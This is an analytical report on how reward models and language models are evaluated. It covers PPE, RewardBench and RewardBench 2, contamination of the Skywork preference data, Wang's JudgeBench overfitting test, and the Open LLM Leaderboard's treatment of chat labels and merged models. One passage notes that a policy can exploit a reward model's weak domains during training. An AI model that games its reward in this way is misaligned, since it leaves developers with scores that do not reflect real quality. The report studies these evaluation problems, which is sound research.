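PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from the same language model, and an automatic check determines which are correct. Frick and colleagues wanted errors that models make naturally, because the deliberately altered responses in some RewardBench items may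 not resemble what a reward model encounters in training.

For the training test, Frick and colleagues chose popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores. A chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers labelled the highest-scoring response to a prompt "chosen" and the response at a randomly selected rank "rejected", using the same random ranks for every reward model. They then used DPO to train nine copies of the chat model, each on the pairs from a different reward model.

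The nine trained models competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three untrained ones for comparison, and received 12,190 votes.

| Reward model used | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct)* | *1178* |
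| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the leading models on RewardBench, came last. Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results among these models, meaning that a higher score tended to go with a chat model that people liked less.

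This finding is weaker than it sounds. Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and only 44 points separate first from last, so the best model would win only about 56% of votes against the worst. Choosing models with high RewardBench scores also removed most of the variation that the benchmark could have explained. For the same reason, height would predict little about success among professional basketball players. The result undermines using the ranking to choose among the leaders, but it doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate bad reward models from good ones.

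PPE predicted the Arena results better, with a correlation of 0.77, but it had some advantages. Its human votes came from the same site as the final test, and Frick and colleagues chose the best predictors after seeing the outcomes, which came from only nine training runs. Several of these researchers had also developed the Athene models, which took the first two places, although voters did not know which model was which.

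Two of their results bear on how to build an aggregate score. Accuracy on individual pairs predicted the outcome best, while agreement with people's overall ranking of chat models predicted almost nothing. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account by the same team, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing models. The choice can matter a lot. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the 29 reward models and judges listed, at 56.6%, but one of the highest rank correlations, at 0.95.

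On nearly every metric, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories also predicted the Arena results better than its average score or its best scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak domain of the reward model during training. RewardBench's weighted average lets a strong section compensate for a weak one, as Reasoning does for StableLM. Ranking by the lowest of the four main section scores would put RM-Mistral-7B back in front, by 58.1 to 55.5.

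### RewardBench 2's six domains

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, partly to reduce the risk of contamination. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, partly for this reason.

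The aggregate score is an unweighted average of the domain scores. Malik and colleagues did not replace Prior Sets, the section on which DPO models did worst, because they wanted items with verifiable answers instead of other people's subjective preferences. They also left debated categories, such as requests that treat the model as human, out of Safety.

The domains still favour some methods over others. Of the 21 leading models in the paper, six are LLM judges and most of the other 15 are classifiers. The table compares the six judges with the other 15.

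| Domain | Items | What it tests | Judges' average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (new) | 475 | Spotting false statements | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following (new) | 160 | Checking rules such as "answer without the letter u" | 53.2 | 44.5 |
| Math | 183 | Finding the correct solution | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying as appropriate | 90.1 | 93.3 |
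| Focus | 495 | Rejecting off-topic answers | 89.5 | 94.0 |
| Ties (new) | 102 | Treating equally correct answers alike | 82.3 | 78.9 |

Judges do better than classifiers in Math and in all three new domains, where they lead by 2.5 to 8.7 points. A likely reason is that a judge can write out its reasoning and check a rule or calculation step by step, whereas a classifier has to produce its score directly. Classifiers do better in Safety and Focus. The comparison is rough because several of the judges are large commercial models and the 21 models are those with the best overall scores. Even so, a leaderboard with only Safety and Focus would make classifiers look much better.

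Ties works differently from the other domains. For the request "Name a color of the rainbow", there are seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores of correct answers and $w$ is the highest score of a wrong one, the two conditions are

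$$s_{\min} > w \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{\min} - w > s_{\max} - s_{\min}.$$

Suppose "red" scores 4.0, "green" 3.6 and "brown" 3.0. The gap is 0.6 and the spread 0.4, so both conditions hold. If "red" scored 5.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the spread would be 1.4 and the second condition would fail. In reinforcement learning, such a reward model would push the language model more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from wrong answers.

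The Ties section penalises preferences between equally correct answers, which ordinary classifier training can produce. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards a gap between the chosen and rejected responses and never teaches the model that two responses are equally good. If labellers have to pick between two correct answers, the classifier may learn a preference from an arbitrary choice. Judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 should do better on Ties, since they can give every correct answer the same rating. But these coarse ratings lose them points in other sections, because a judge that gives its top rating to two of four responses, only one of which is correct, receives half credit.

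Models that compare two responses, such as the second-place open model in the first RewardBench paper, fit the new format poorly. They don't score individual responses, so an evaluator would have to run many comparisons per prompt and convert the results into scores. DPO models do score each response, and subtracting the reference model's value should keep common answers such as "red" from scoring higher merely because they are common, but it is unclear how well this works on Ties.

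Ties has about a fifth as many items as Focus but the same weight. Without Ties, the specialised judge in third place would fall to fifth, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise from 14th to a tie for eighth. Ai2's own 70-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 88.3 on Ties, would fall from 11th to 16th. Malik and colleagues say that they did not tune the benchmark to their own models.

Category weights can also change which training data scores higher. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets, one from Ai2's Tülu project and one from the company Skywork. Tülu data helped most with Factuality, while Skywork data helped with Focus and Safety. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Skywork version leads 70.5 to 69.4. If Factuality counted double, the Tülu version would lead 70.2 to 69.3.

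The first RewardBench may also have influenced what developers built. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and took this as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had optimised for the first benchmark. If so, its sections steered development by shaping what reward models learned. But Malik and colleagues had trained their own models in a controlled way from a few base models and two datasets, and scores for more varied models would probably agree less closely even without metric capture.

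### Predicting results in use

The strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N performance was measured on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the results. Focus and Ties correlated less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the tests not covering those skills. They used a fairly weak language model to write the candidate responses because stronger models produced too many correct ones for the choice between them to reveal much. The correlation may therefore not hold for stronger models.

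RewardBench 2's equal section weights can mislead. Two reward models trained only on Skywork data, starting from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark. Several trained on Tülu data from the same starting point scored about 60, but most of them chose better responses in best-of-N tests, scoring as high as 53.6, compared with 49.2 and 50.0 for the Skywork pair. The seven best-of-N tests don't measure safety, so the Skywork models' strength in safety didn't raise their results. A developer who cares about safety would have reason to keep the equal weights.

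In the other experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train Tülu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. For comparison, a version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO | Best-of-N result |
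|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu lineage, trained on data including Tülu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu lineage, deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tülu lineage, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The three deliberately poor models were trained on reversed preferences and have the lowest benchmark scores. Among the nine good models of the Tülu lineage, the one that ranked eighth on RewardBench 2 produced the best result after PPO, 60.7. Frick and colleagues found a similar pattern among the leaders on the first RewardBench.

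Lineage had a much larger effect. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at choosing among finished responses, but it raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points. It came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and Tülu 3 8B share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta and Ai2 trained them differently afterwards. A shared lineage therefore has to include the later training as well as the base model. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the gap remained.

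The cause is less certain. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its close relatives. A reward model from another lineage might therefore push the policy towards a style unlike its own. It may also be less accurate on the kinds of responses the policy produces as training proceeds. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so neither problem can build up over many steps.

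The PPE experiment suggests that the rule isn't universal. Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family, brought no improvement, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, raised the Arena score by 26 points. They used DPO on responses collected in advance and judged the results by people's votes, while Malik and colleagues used PPO and standard tests, so the effect of lineage may depend on the training algorithm or the measure of success.

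For PPO, Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of the top entry instead of the finished model. Developers would use the same data and settings to train a new reward model on a model from the policy's own lineage. They can do this only if the top entry's developer has published the recipe. They would also want to know which training data and methods do well across several base models, but a ranking of finished reward models gives only indirect evidence of that.

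## RewardBench's warning flag for contaminated training data

In October 2024, Ai2 began flagging RewardBench entries for contamination, meaning overlap between a model's training data and the test items. The flag covered models known to have used one dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs from the company Skywork. Flagged models kept their scores and ranks. In 2025, Zhilin Wang, who had led work on a competing open dataset, objected that such a flag penalises developers who publish their data and spares those who withhold it.

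### The overlap with test prompts

Skywork released its dataset in September 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in the company's technical report, *Skywork-Reward*, how they selected the pairs from seven public datasets. A 27-billion-parameter classifier trained on these pairs took first place on RewardBench with a score of 93.8. The same base model scored only 88.1 when trained on Preference 700K, a much larger public mixture, so other developers had good reason to copy Skywork's choice of data.

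Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from datasets made with a method called Magpie, which gives a chat model the opening of its chat format without a user message, so that the model writes a plausible one. The largest source of contamination was Magpie Ultra, which was generated this way with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the test prompts and that the model had then reproduced them. Exactly how the prompts got into the data is uncertain, partly because some RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets. The lists of matching prompts on Hugging Face date from 9 October 2024.

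Lambert's matching script breaks each prompt into every sequence of 7 to 13 consecutive words, then counts the sequences that a test prompt and a training prompt share. One shared sequence is enough for a match. If two prompts share a single unbroken run of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 13 and no repeated sequences, the score is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L - n + 1) = 7L - 63.$$

A run of exactly seven matching words scores 1, and a run of 13 scores 28. Lambert's three examples score 2,128, 350 and 294, from runs of 313, 59 and 51 words, so they are clearly the same prompts. A seven-word match could be a stock phrase, such as "find the sum of all possible values".

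| Test items | Matches | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Code, six languages (44 to 53 matches each) | 297 | 984 | 30% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 32 | 100 | 32% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 31 | 100 | 31% |
| XSTest, requests to refuse | 2 | 154 | 1% |
| LLMBar | 36 | 419 | 9% |
| AlpacaEval | 32 | 290 | 11% |
| MT Bench | 10 | 105 | 10% |
| Whole benchmark, including items without matches | 673 | 2,985 | 23% |

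These shares are upper limits. The published script searches each of Skywork's sources separately and adds up the results, so a test prompt that matches two sources counts twice. It also compares only prompts, so it counts cases where the training data paired the same question with different responses. Training on those would have given a model some help, but would not have shown it the test's answers.

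### The flag and the second version of the data

Ai2 added a "contamination note" to the leaderboard's code in about October 2024. About a month later, a contributor, arielgera, extended the list of flagged models in *add more contaminated models to the list*. Lambert questioned two of the additions because their developer had just told him the models were not contaminated. The contributor replied that Hugging Face listed them as trained on the first version of Skywork's data, and Lambert accepted the change. The organisers were therefore relying on what developers chose to disclose.

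Skywork responded quickly. It ran Lambert's script, removed 4,957 pairs from the Magpie Ultra portion and released the rest as version 0.2. The RewardBench team had told the company about the overlap while it was writing its report, so the finding itself may have prompted this response more than the public flag did. Skywork strongly recommended the new version for any work involving RewardBench on the page for its retrained models.

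The new version reduced the contamination but did not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues report that the number of training prompts with a match fell from 5,402 to 445, while the number of test prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. They had not removed matches from the other sources because they judged the remaining overlap scattered and probably harmless. Lambert's own cleaned copy removed matches from those sources too.

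Retraining on version 0.2 raised the scores slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller one. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues argued that real contamination should have made the original scores higher, and suggested that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences unlike RewardBench's. The gains were small, though, and using a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs could have contributed to them. Still, the overlap probably didn't inflate these two models' scores by much. Visitors could learn about a model's training history from the flag, but the evidence didn't support reading it as a sign of an exaggerated score.

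The flag was also narrow because Lambert's stated criterion was use of the Skywork dataset. A model could have at least as much overlap from another source and not be flagged. Preference 700K, for example, contained 15,349 prompts that matched RewardBench, covering 800 test prompts by the same count that gave 673 for Skywork. Several well-known reward models, including ArmoRM, had trained on it.

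### How far the dataset spread

Skywork's page lists the top 12 RewardBench entries in October 2024. Five were Skywork's own, and at least three others used its data or built on its models. Those eight were all six sequence classifiers in the list, one custom classifier and one generative model. A visitor comparing the leading models by type was therefore looking at the same data, or models derived from it, under three labels.

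The concentration lasted. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. This is Skywork's own account and makes Skywork look influential, but the October list supports it.

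Later papers only partly switched to the cleaned version. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started from it to build a much larger dataset. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested the retrained 8-billion-parameter model and reported that the developers of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, another leading reward model, derived their training data from version 0.2. But *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) still listed Skywork's models under their original names as baselines, nine months after the cleaned version came out. Researchers who switched may have been responding to the flag, to Skywork's advice or simply to a newer version number.

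The 2026 paper describes the retrained model's RewardBench score as decontaminated but doesn't mention the remaining matches. It also reports that the model ranked first at release, whereas Skywork lists it as seventh overall and first among models of its size.

### Zhilin Wang's objection

In July 2025, Skywork released a second generation of reward models, trained on data from a pool of 40 million preference pairs. This time, it did not release the dataset. The strongest model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, scored 97.8 on RewardBench and 96.0 on RM-Bench, where the previous best was about 86. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) found such large gains on so many benchmarks hard to believe and pointed out that nobody outside Skywork could check the data for overlap with the benchmarks.

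Wang thought Lambert's flag gave developers a reason to hide their training data. Anyone can search a published dataset for test prompts, but a developer can avoid that search by publishing only the finished model. Wang compared this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and honest sellers leave the market. Developers who work openly might likewise stop competing.

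Wang had a stake in the matter as first author on *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which came with an openly licensed dataset and a reward model that led RewardBench on 1 October 2024. Eight days later, the lists on Hugging Face included 65 matches between RewardBench and HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang's team had extended. The search was possible only because the data was public, which illustrates the argument rather well.

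It is unclear whether the flag caused any developer to withhold data. Skywork published its data in 2024, received the flag, and withheld its data in 2025, which fits Wang's account. But it had also spent about nine months on human annotation in between, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the result private.

### The JudgeBench test

Without the data, Wang looked for indirect signs that the new models had overfitted to a benchmark. JudgeBench, a set of difficult items for testing LLM judges, includes 154 multiple-choice knowledge questions. Each prompt includes an instruction to finish by writing the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still stated an answer, so a reward model judging their substance should have scored about the same.

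| Skywork reward model | Points lost | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, v0.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.5 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| First generation, v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| V2-40M (Llama 3.1 8B) | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |

The 40M model, the strongest, lost 13.6 points, while the others lost about 5 each. It fell below the ordinary V2 model, which had trained on less data. Wang concluded that the 40M model was substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the others.

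The other models also dropped by about 5 points. Skywork released its first dataset the month before the JudgeBench paper appeared, so the v0.1 model is unlikely to have trained on JudgeBench items. Its accuracy probably fell because the edit made the task harder, perhaps by removing a conspicuous statement of the final answer. If so, only about 8 points of the 40M model's 13.6-point drop need another explanation.

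That remainder is suggestive but small. Each item is worth 0.65 points, so the 40M model lost 21 items and the ordinary V2 model lost seven. The test covers one section of one benchmark, and Wang gives no margins of error. It also can't distinguish a model trained on JudgeBench items from one that had seen the same answer format in other training data. Wang called the result possible evidence of gaming, not proof, and acknowledged that the design was imperfect.

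Wang's immediate remedy was to label every entry as open-source, open-weight or closed-source. An open-source developer publishes a full recipe including the data, an open-weight developer publishes only the model, and a closed-source developer publishes neither. Skywork's 2024 models would fall in the first group and its 2025 models in the second. Developers that avoided the warning flag by withholding data would then still get a visible label. The labels would not identify contamination, however, so honest and dishonest open-weight developers would get the same one. The labels would change developers' incentives only if visitors trusted open-source entries more.

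Wang also proposed benchmarks with secret test data, and a standard test in which each reward model trains the same language model. That test would be harder to game but expensive.

### Skywork's decontamination checks

Skywork does not seem to have replied to Wang directly, but the later version of its paper, presented at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, addresses the same concerns. Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to remove any training example that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, a looser filter than the seven-word rule of 2024. They then searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five words and had a language model examine the matches. It found no real contamination. That model dates from late July 2025, so this second check must have come after Wang's post.

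The first filter makes Wang's result harder to explain. JudgeBench's instruction to repeat the answer letter includes a 15-word sentence, so the filter should have caught any training prompt that contained it. Such prompts could have survived if the researchers had dismissed the sentence as a common phrase, and they did set aside about 23% of the first round's matches as false positives. A reworded instruction or a paraphrased question would also have passed, because both checks start by matching exact sequences of words. Wang had raised this weakness in July, and outsiders would need access to the data to test for it.

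Other evidence suggests that the new models do well on more than old benchmarks. The 40M model scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2, whose prompts were mostly unreleased before June 2025, compared with 76.5 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Liu and colleagues also ran the kind of training test that Wang had found missing, using reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B with different reward models and averaging the results on four chat tests. The average was 40.9 with the ordinary V2 model and 34.4 with the best earlier Skywork model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 52.3 and 49.0. They did not report this test for the 40M model, which had lost 13.6 points on JudgeBench.

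## The Open LLM Leaderboard's model-type labels

From 2023 until March 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available language models by automatic tests. At first its labels separated instruction-tuned models from those trained with reinforcement learning, but a later revision put both, along with DPO models, under one "chat" label. The organisers also hid merged models, which combine the weights of existing models. In the leaderboard's discussion threads, submitters argued much more about the decision to hide merges than about the chat label.

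*Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib et al., 2024) traces the leaderboard to Hugging Face's RLHF team, which had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible. The team wanted one place where every model answered the same questions in the same order. About 2 million people visited in ten months. Some came to find a good open model, and others to compare their own training methods with the best existing ones and earn public recognition. Hugging Face's citation entry for the leaderboard lists nine authors, including RewardBench's Nathan Lambert.

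### Labels for training methods

The labels changed at least twice.

| Period | Model-type labels |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 version | Pretrained; fine-tuned; with RL |
| From mid-2023 | Pretrained; fine-tuned; instruction-tuned; RL-tuned |
| From about early 2024 | Pretrained; continuously pretrained; fine-tuned on domain-specific datasets; chat models (RLHF, DPO, IFT, ...); base merges and moerges |

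In the earliest scheme, "fine-tuned" meant instruction-tuned, according to the page text in a code change by Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer. A user then suggested separating models trained to follow instructions from those trained further on other data. Fourrier agreed and asked for help in *Re-labelling models to separate different kinds of fine-tuning*, a thread from before late August 2023. A volunteer kept the pretrained and RL labels and relabelled the other models using their model cards, which are descriptions written by the uploaders. The volunteer labelled a model instruction-tuned if its card mentioned following instructions, and fine-tuned if it didn't. The label therefore depended partly on how thoroughly an uploader had described the model.

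Some users doubted that the distinction was worth making. In *What exactly is difference between "finetuned" and "instruction-tuned"?*, felixz argued that almost every modern model had some instruction tuning. Fourrier replied that many older models, and some newer ones for fields such as medicine and law, had none. Fourrier added that different types could perform differently on the leaderboard's tests, so it made sense to let users compare models "category wise".

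The leaderboard seems to have switched to a single chat label in a commit titled "change model types available at submission time". The commit appears in the *Commit History* of a copied leaderboard, where the neighbouring entries suggest early 2024. Its title gives no reason for the change. Hugging Face's *FAQ* explains the categories only in general terms, as a way to make comparisons "both fair and meaningful" by reflecting each model's training stages and methods. By that standard, the new chat label was worse than what it replaced, because it covered instruction fine-tuning (IFT), DPO and RLHF together.

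There were practical reasons to combine labels, though they may not have been the organisers' reasons. A model trained with RLHF has usually been through instruction tuning first, so it fitted two of the old labels. DPO had no obvious place in the 2023 scheme, which had no label for preference training without reinforcement learning. Outsiders also often can't tell how a model was trained. In *Update model types*, a user asked the maintainer of an Italian leaderboard to adopt the newer categories. The maintainer replied that for some models there was no way to determine whether they had been fine-tuned, RL-tuned or continuously pretrained.

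The combined label did not end the confusion. In the data from the leaderboard's first version, Hugging Face lists pythia-1b-dpo as a chat model but mistral-7b-distilabel-truthy-dpo as "fine-tuned on domain-specific datasets", although both names include "dpo". A researcher who filtered for chat models to find examples of DPO would have missed the second one.

The leaderboard took each model's type from its submission form, and anyone could submit a model. In *Please remove the wrong item*, for example, JosephusCheung reported that someone else had submitted the chat model CausalLM/72B-preview as a pretrained one, and Hugging Face corrected the entry. Pretrained models are the natural baseline for studying alignment methods, so including chat models among them makes the gain from alignment training look smaller.

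### Why merged models disappeared from the default view

A merge is made by running a script that blends the weights of two or more downloaded models, with no training. A "moerge" instead uses existing models as the "experts" in a larger one. By late 2023, merges of small models filled much of the top of the ranking. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, the user ajibawa-2023 complained that when people put full effort into fine-tuning a model, someone would soon merge it with others and overtake them.

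Fourrier did not want a separate leaderboard for merges, because some were of high quality, but suggested giving them their own category and changing the default display. Hugging Face added its first automatic check for merges on 19 December 2023, according to its code history. Its *Commit History* lists the next steps without dates: "Added checkbox for merges" and then "Incorrectly tagged merges are now flagged". After these changes, the page hid merges unless a visitor chose to show them.

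Fourrier gave several reasons over the following weeks. A volunteer named adamo1139 had opened a thread, *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, to find untagged merges, and Fourrier wrote there that people had abused the leaderboard by filling it with merges of merges of merges. Another reason was that most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune, and the data and licences behind a merge were hard to trace. The most important point for research came in a further reply in the thread. Merges were often good models, but they involved no advance in data or training method, so a visitor looking for the best method would find a blend of other people's work.

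Merges also seemed to score better than they performed in use. Phil337, a hobbyist who tested many models, estimated that one ordinary fine-tune with a score of 66.7 was about as good in use as merges scoring around 76. Phil337 suspected that each parent model had been trained on a few test questions and that merging added these together. Fourrier and colleagues later confirmed that parents had accidentally contaminated merges several times because their instruction data included material from two of the tests, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. They also suggested that choosing parents by their scores on certain tests may produce a merge that improves on those tests and little else, but thought this needed more research.

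Submitters who had done well under the old display objected. One of them, gate369, wrote in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* about having reached first place several times, which the default ranking no longer showed. The option to show merges was also next to the options for flagged and deleted models, which gate369 thought made merging look disreputable. Fourrier answered that the root problem was lineage. People know the base model and the new data behind an ordinary fine-tune, whereas a merge might descend from models that no longer exist.

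The complaint about association had some basis. The FAQ describes a flag as a report of unfair performance, such as training on the test data or copying another model without credit. Once the organisers also flagged merges that lacked the right tag, careless uploaders got the same mark as dishonest ones. Flags were sometimes wrong, too. A developer of SUS-Chat-34B reported a flag on a model that was a direct fine-tune, and adamo1139 reported false flags on two personal models and on Mistral's official Mixtral Instruct. At the time there was no working way to remove them. A flag also took a model out of the leaderboard's default view, whereas RewardBench's contamination flag didn't change a model's place in the ranking.

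### DPO on top of merges

A merged model that someone later fine-tuned still counted as a merge, so the category included models trained with alignment methods such as DPO. Of the 13 models in adamo1139's first list of untagged merges, nine were built on top of a merge, and three of those nine had DPO in their names. One participant in the earlier thread had described DPO training of merges as particularly popular. The default view therefore hid a good deal of amateur experimentation with DPO, although the organisers were targeting merging.

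These models would have been poor evidence about DPO anyway. Lelantos-DPO-7B, for example, came from applying DPO to a merge of mostly unspecified models, and one of the known parents was itself a DPO model. Its score could reflect either round of DPO, the merging or the undisclosed parents. Hiding it mattered little to a researcher measuring the effect of DPO, but more to one surveying what people were trying.

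Some uploaders responded to the new rules by adding tags. The developer TomGrc updated two models, and Fourrier removed their flags. But the filter worked only if uploaders were honest, and untagged merges ended up under other labels. One user found that filtering for pretrained models produced a list made up mostly of merges, and osanseviero, in *BugFix*, reported several more. Adamo1139 noticed that some uploaders published almost nothing about how they had made their models, and suspected that they were avoiding detection. Fourrier had already added a minimum length for model cards but had no full solution, and pointed out that large companies were disclosing less too. Zhilin Wang later objected that contamination flags penalise openness, and that objection applies here too.

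The problem continued in the leaderboard's second version. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, the user fblgit pointed to entries whose own descriptions said "merged", and asked the organisers to enforce the rule or drop the selector. The threads show people changing their tags and disclosures, but not what they trained next, so it is unclear whether the default view led anyone to give up merging.

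### The second version's tests and scores

On 26 June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests. Fourrier and colleagues explained that models had reached human-level scores on several of the old tests, that some models had probably trained on the questions, and that some tests contained errors. For example, the scoring software for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stopped reading an answer at a colon, which lowered the scores of wordy models.

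| New test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, with ten options per question instead of four |
| GPQA | Expert-level questions in biology, physics, chemistry and other fields |
| MuSR | Reasoning over texts of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of school competition mathematics |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as including a given word |
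| BBH | 23 varied tasks in reasoning, language and world knowledge |

They also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned zero. If $s$ is the raw score and $b$ the score from guessing, both out of 100, the new score is

$$100 \times \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s-b}{100-b}\right).$$

On a test with two options, $b$ is 50, so each raw point above chance counts as two. On a test with ten options, each counts as 1.1, and on IFEval, where guessing earns nothing, each counts as one. Fourrier and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A scores 0 on a written-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40, which is below chance, becomes 0, so B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

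The new tests and scale reordered the ranking. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Five well-known models stayed fairly stable near the top. The revised version of Hugging Face's announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, lists Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct first with 43.02 and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct second with 36.67.

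In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions on the mathematics test because its software had rejected some correct answers over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on that test rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. These moves were larger than any at the relaunch, although the models themselves had not changed.

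### A curated list of models

The revision also introduced "maintainer's choice", a list of models that the Hugging Face team and the community picked by hand. The leaderboard had evaluated more than 7,000 models, but Fourrier and colleagues had noticed that people used few of them. The most used were new base models from companies with a lot of computing power, along with some good chat models. The list included models from large companies, collectives such as EleutherAI and a few prolific individual users. According to the FAQ, visitors could press a button to see only these models. Hugging Face's published data for the second version has a column called "Official Providers" instead, which suggests that the criterion moved from quality towards the identity of the developer.

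Curation affected the evaluation queue as well as the display. The leaderboard had previously evaluated models in the order they arrived, but now it gave priority to the curated list and to models with the most user votes. This was a sensible way to ration spare computing time, but a new alignment method from an unknown student would probably wait longer than another release from Meta. Some users distrusted the selection. One called it "probably a friends list" and complained that their own model, apparently once the top Mistral 7B model on the leaderboard, had never appeared among the recommended models.

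### What the chat label could show about alignment methods

The first top ten of the leaderboard's second version included eight chat or instruction-tuned models, judging by their names and the announcement's description of Cohere's Command R+. One of the six tests, IFEval, measures instruction-following, and Hugging Face acknowledged that the test's format favours chat models over pretrained ones, so a base model could know just as much as a chat model and still rank lower. The ranking therefore does not show that alignment training raises ability in general. Qwen1.5-110B, a base model, still ranked seventh, one place above its chat version.

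Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is more informative than comparing labels, because both models share the same pretraining. On GPQA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 and its base model scored 19.67. Fourrier and colleagues wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. But the comparison covers all of Meta's additional training, so it can't show which step lowered the score.

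Gains are hard to attribute for the same reason. Suppose a base model averages 20, rises to 27 after supervised instruction tuning, and reaches 30 after DPO. If its developer submits only the first and last versions, the leaderboard lists a base model at 20 and a chat model at 30, and a reader could easily credit DPO with all ten points instead of three. To separate the two gains, the developer would also have to submit the middle version, and the reader would have to know which training stage it came from, since it would have the same chat label as the final model.

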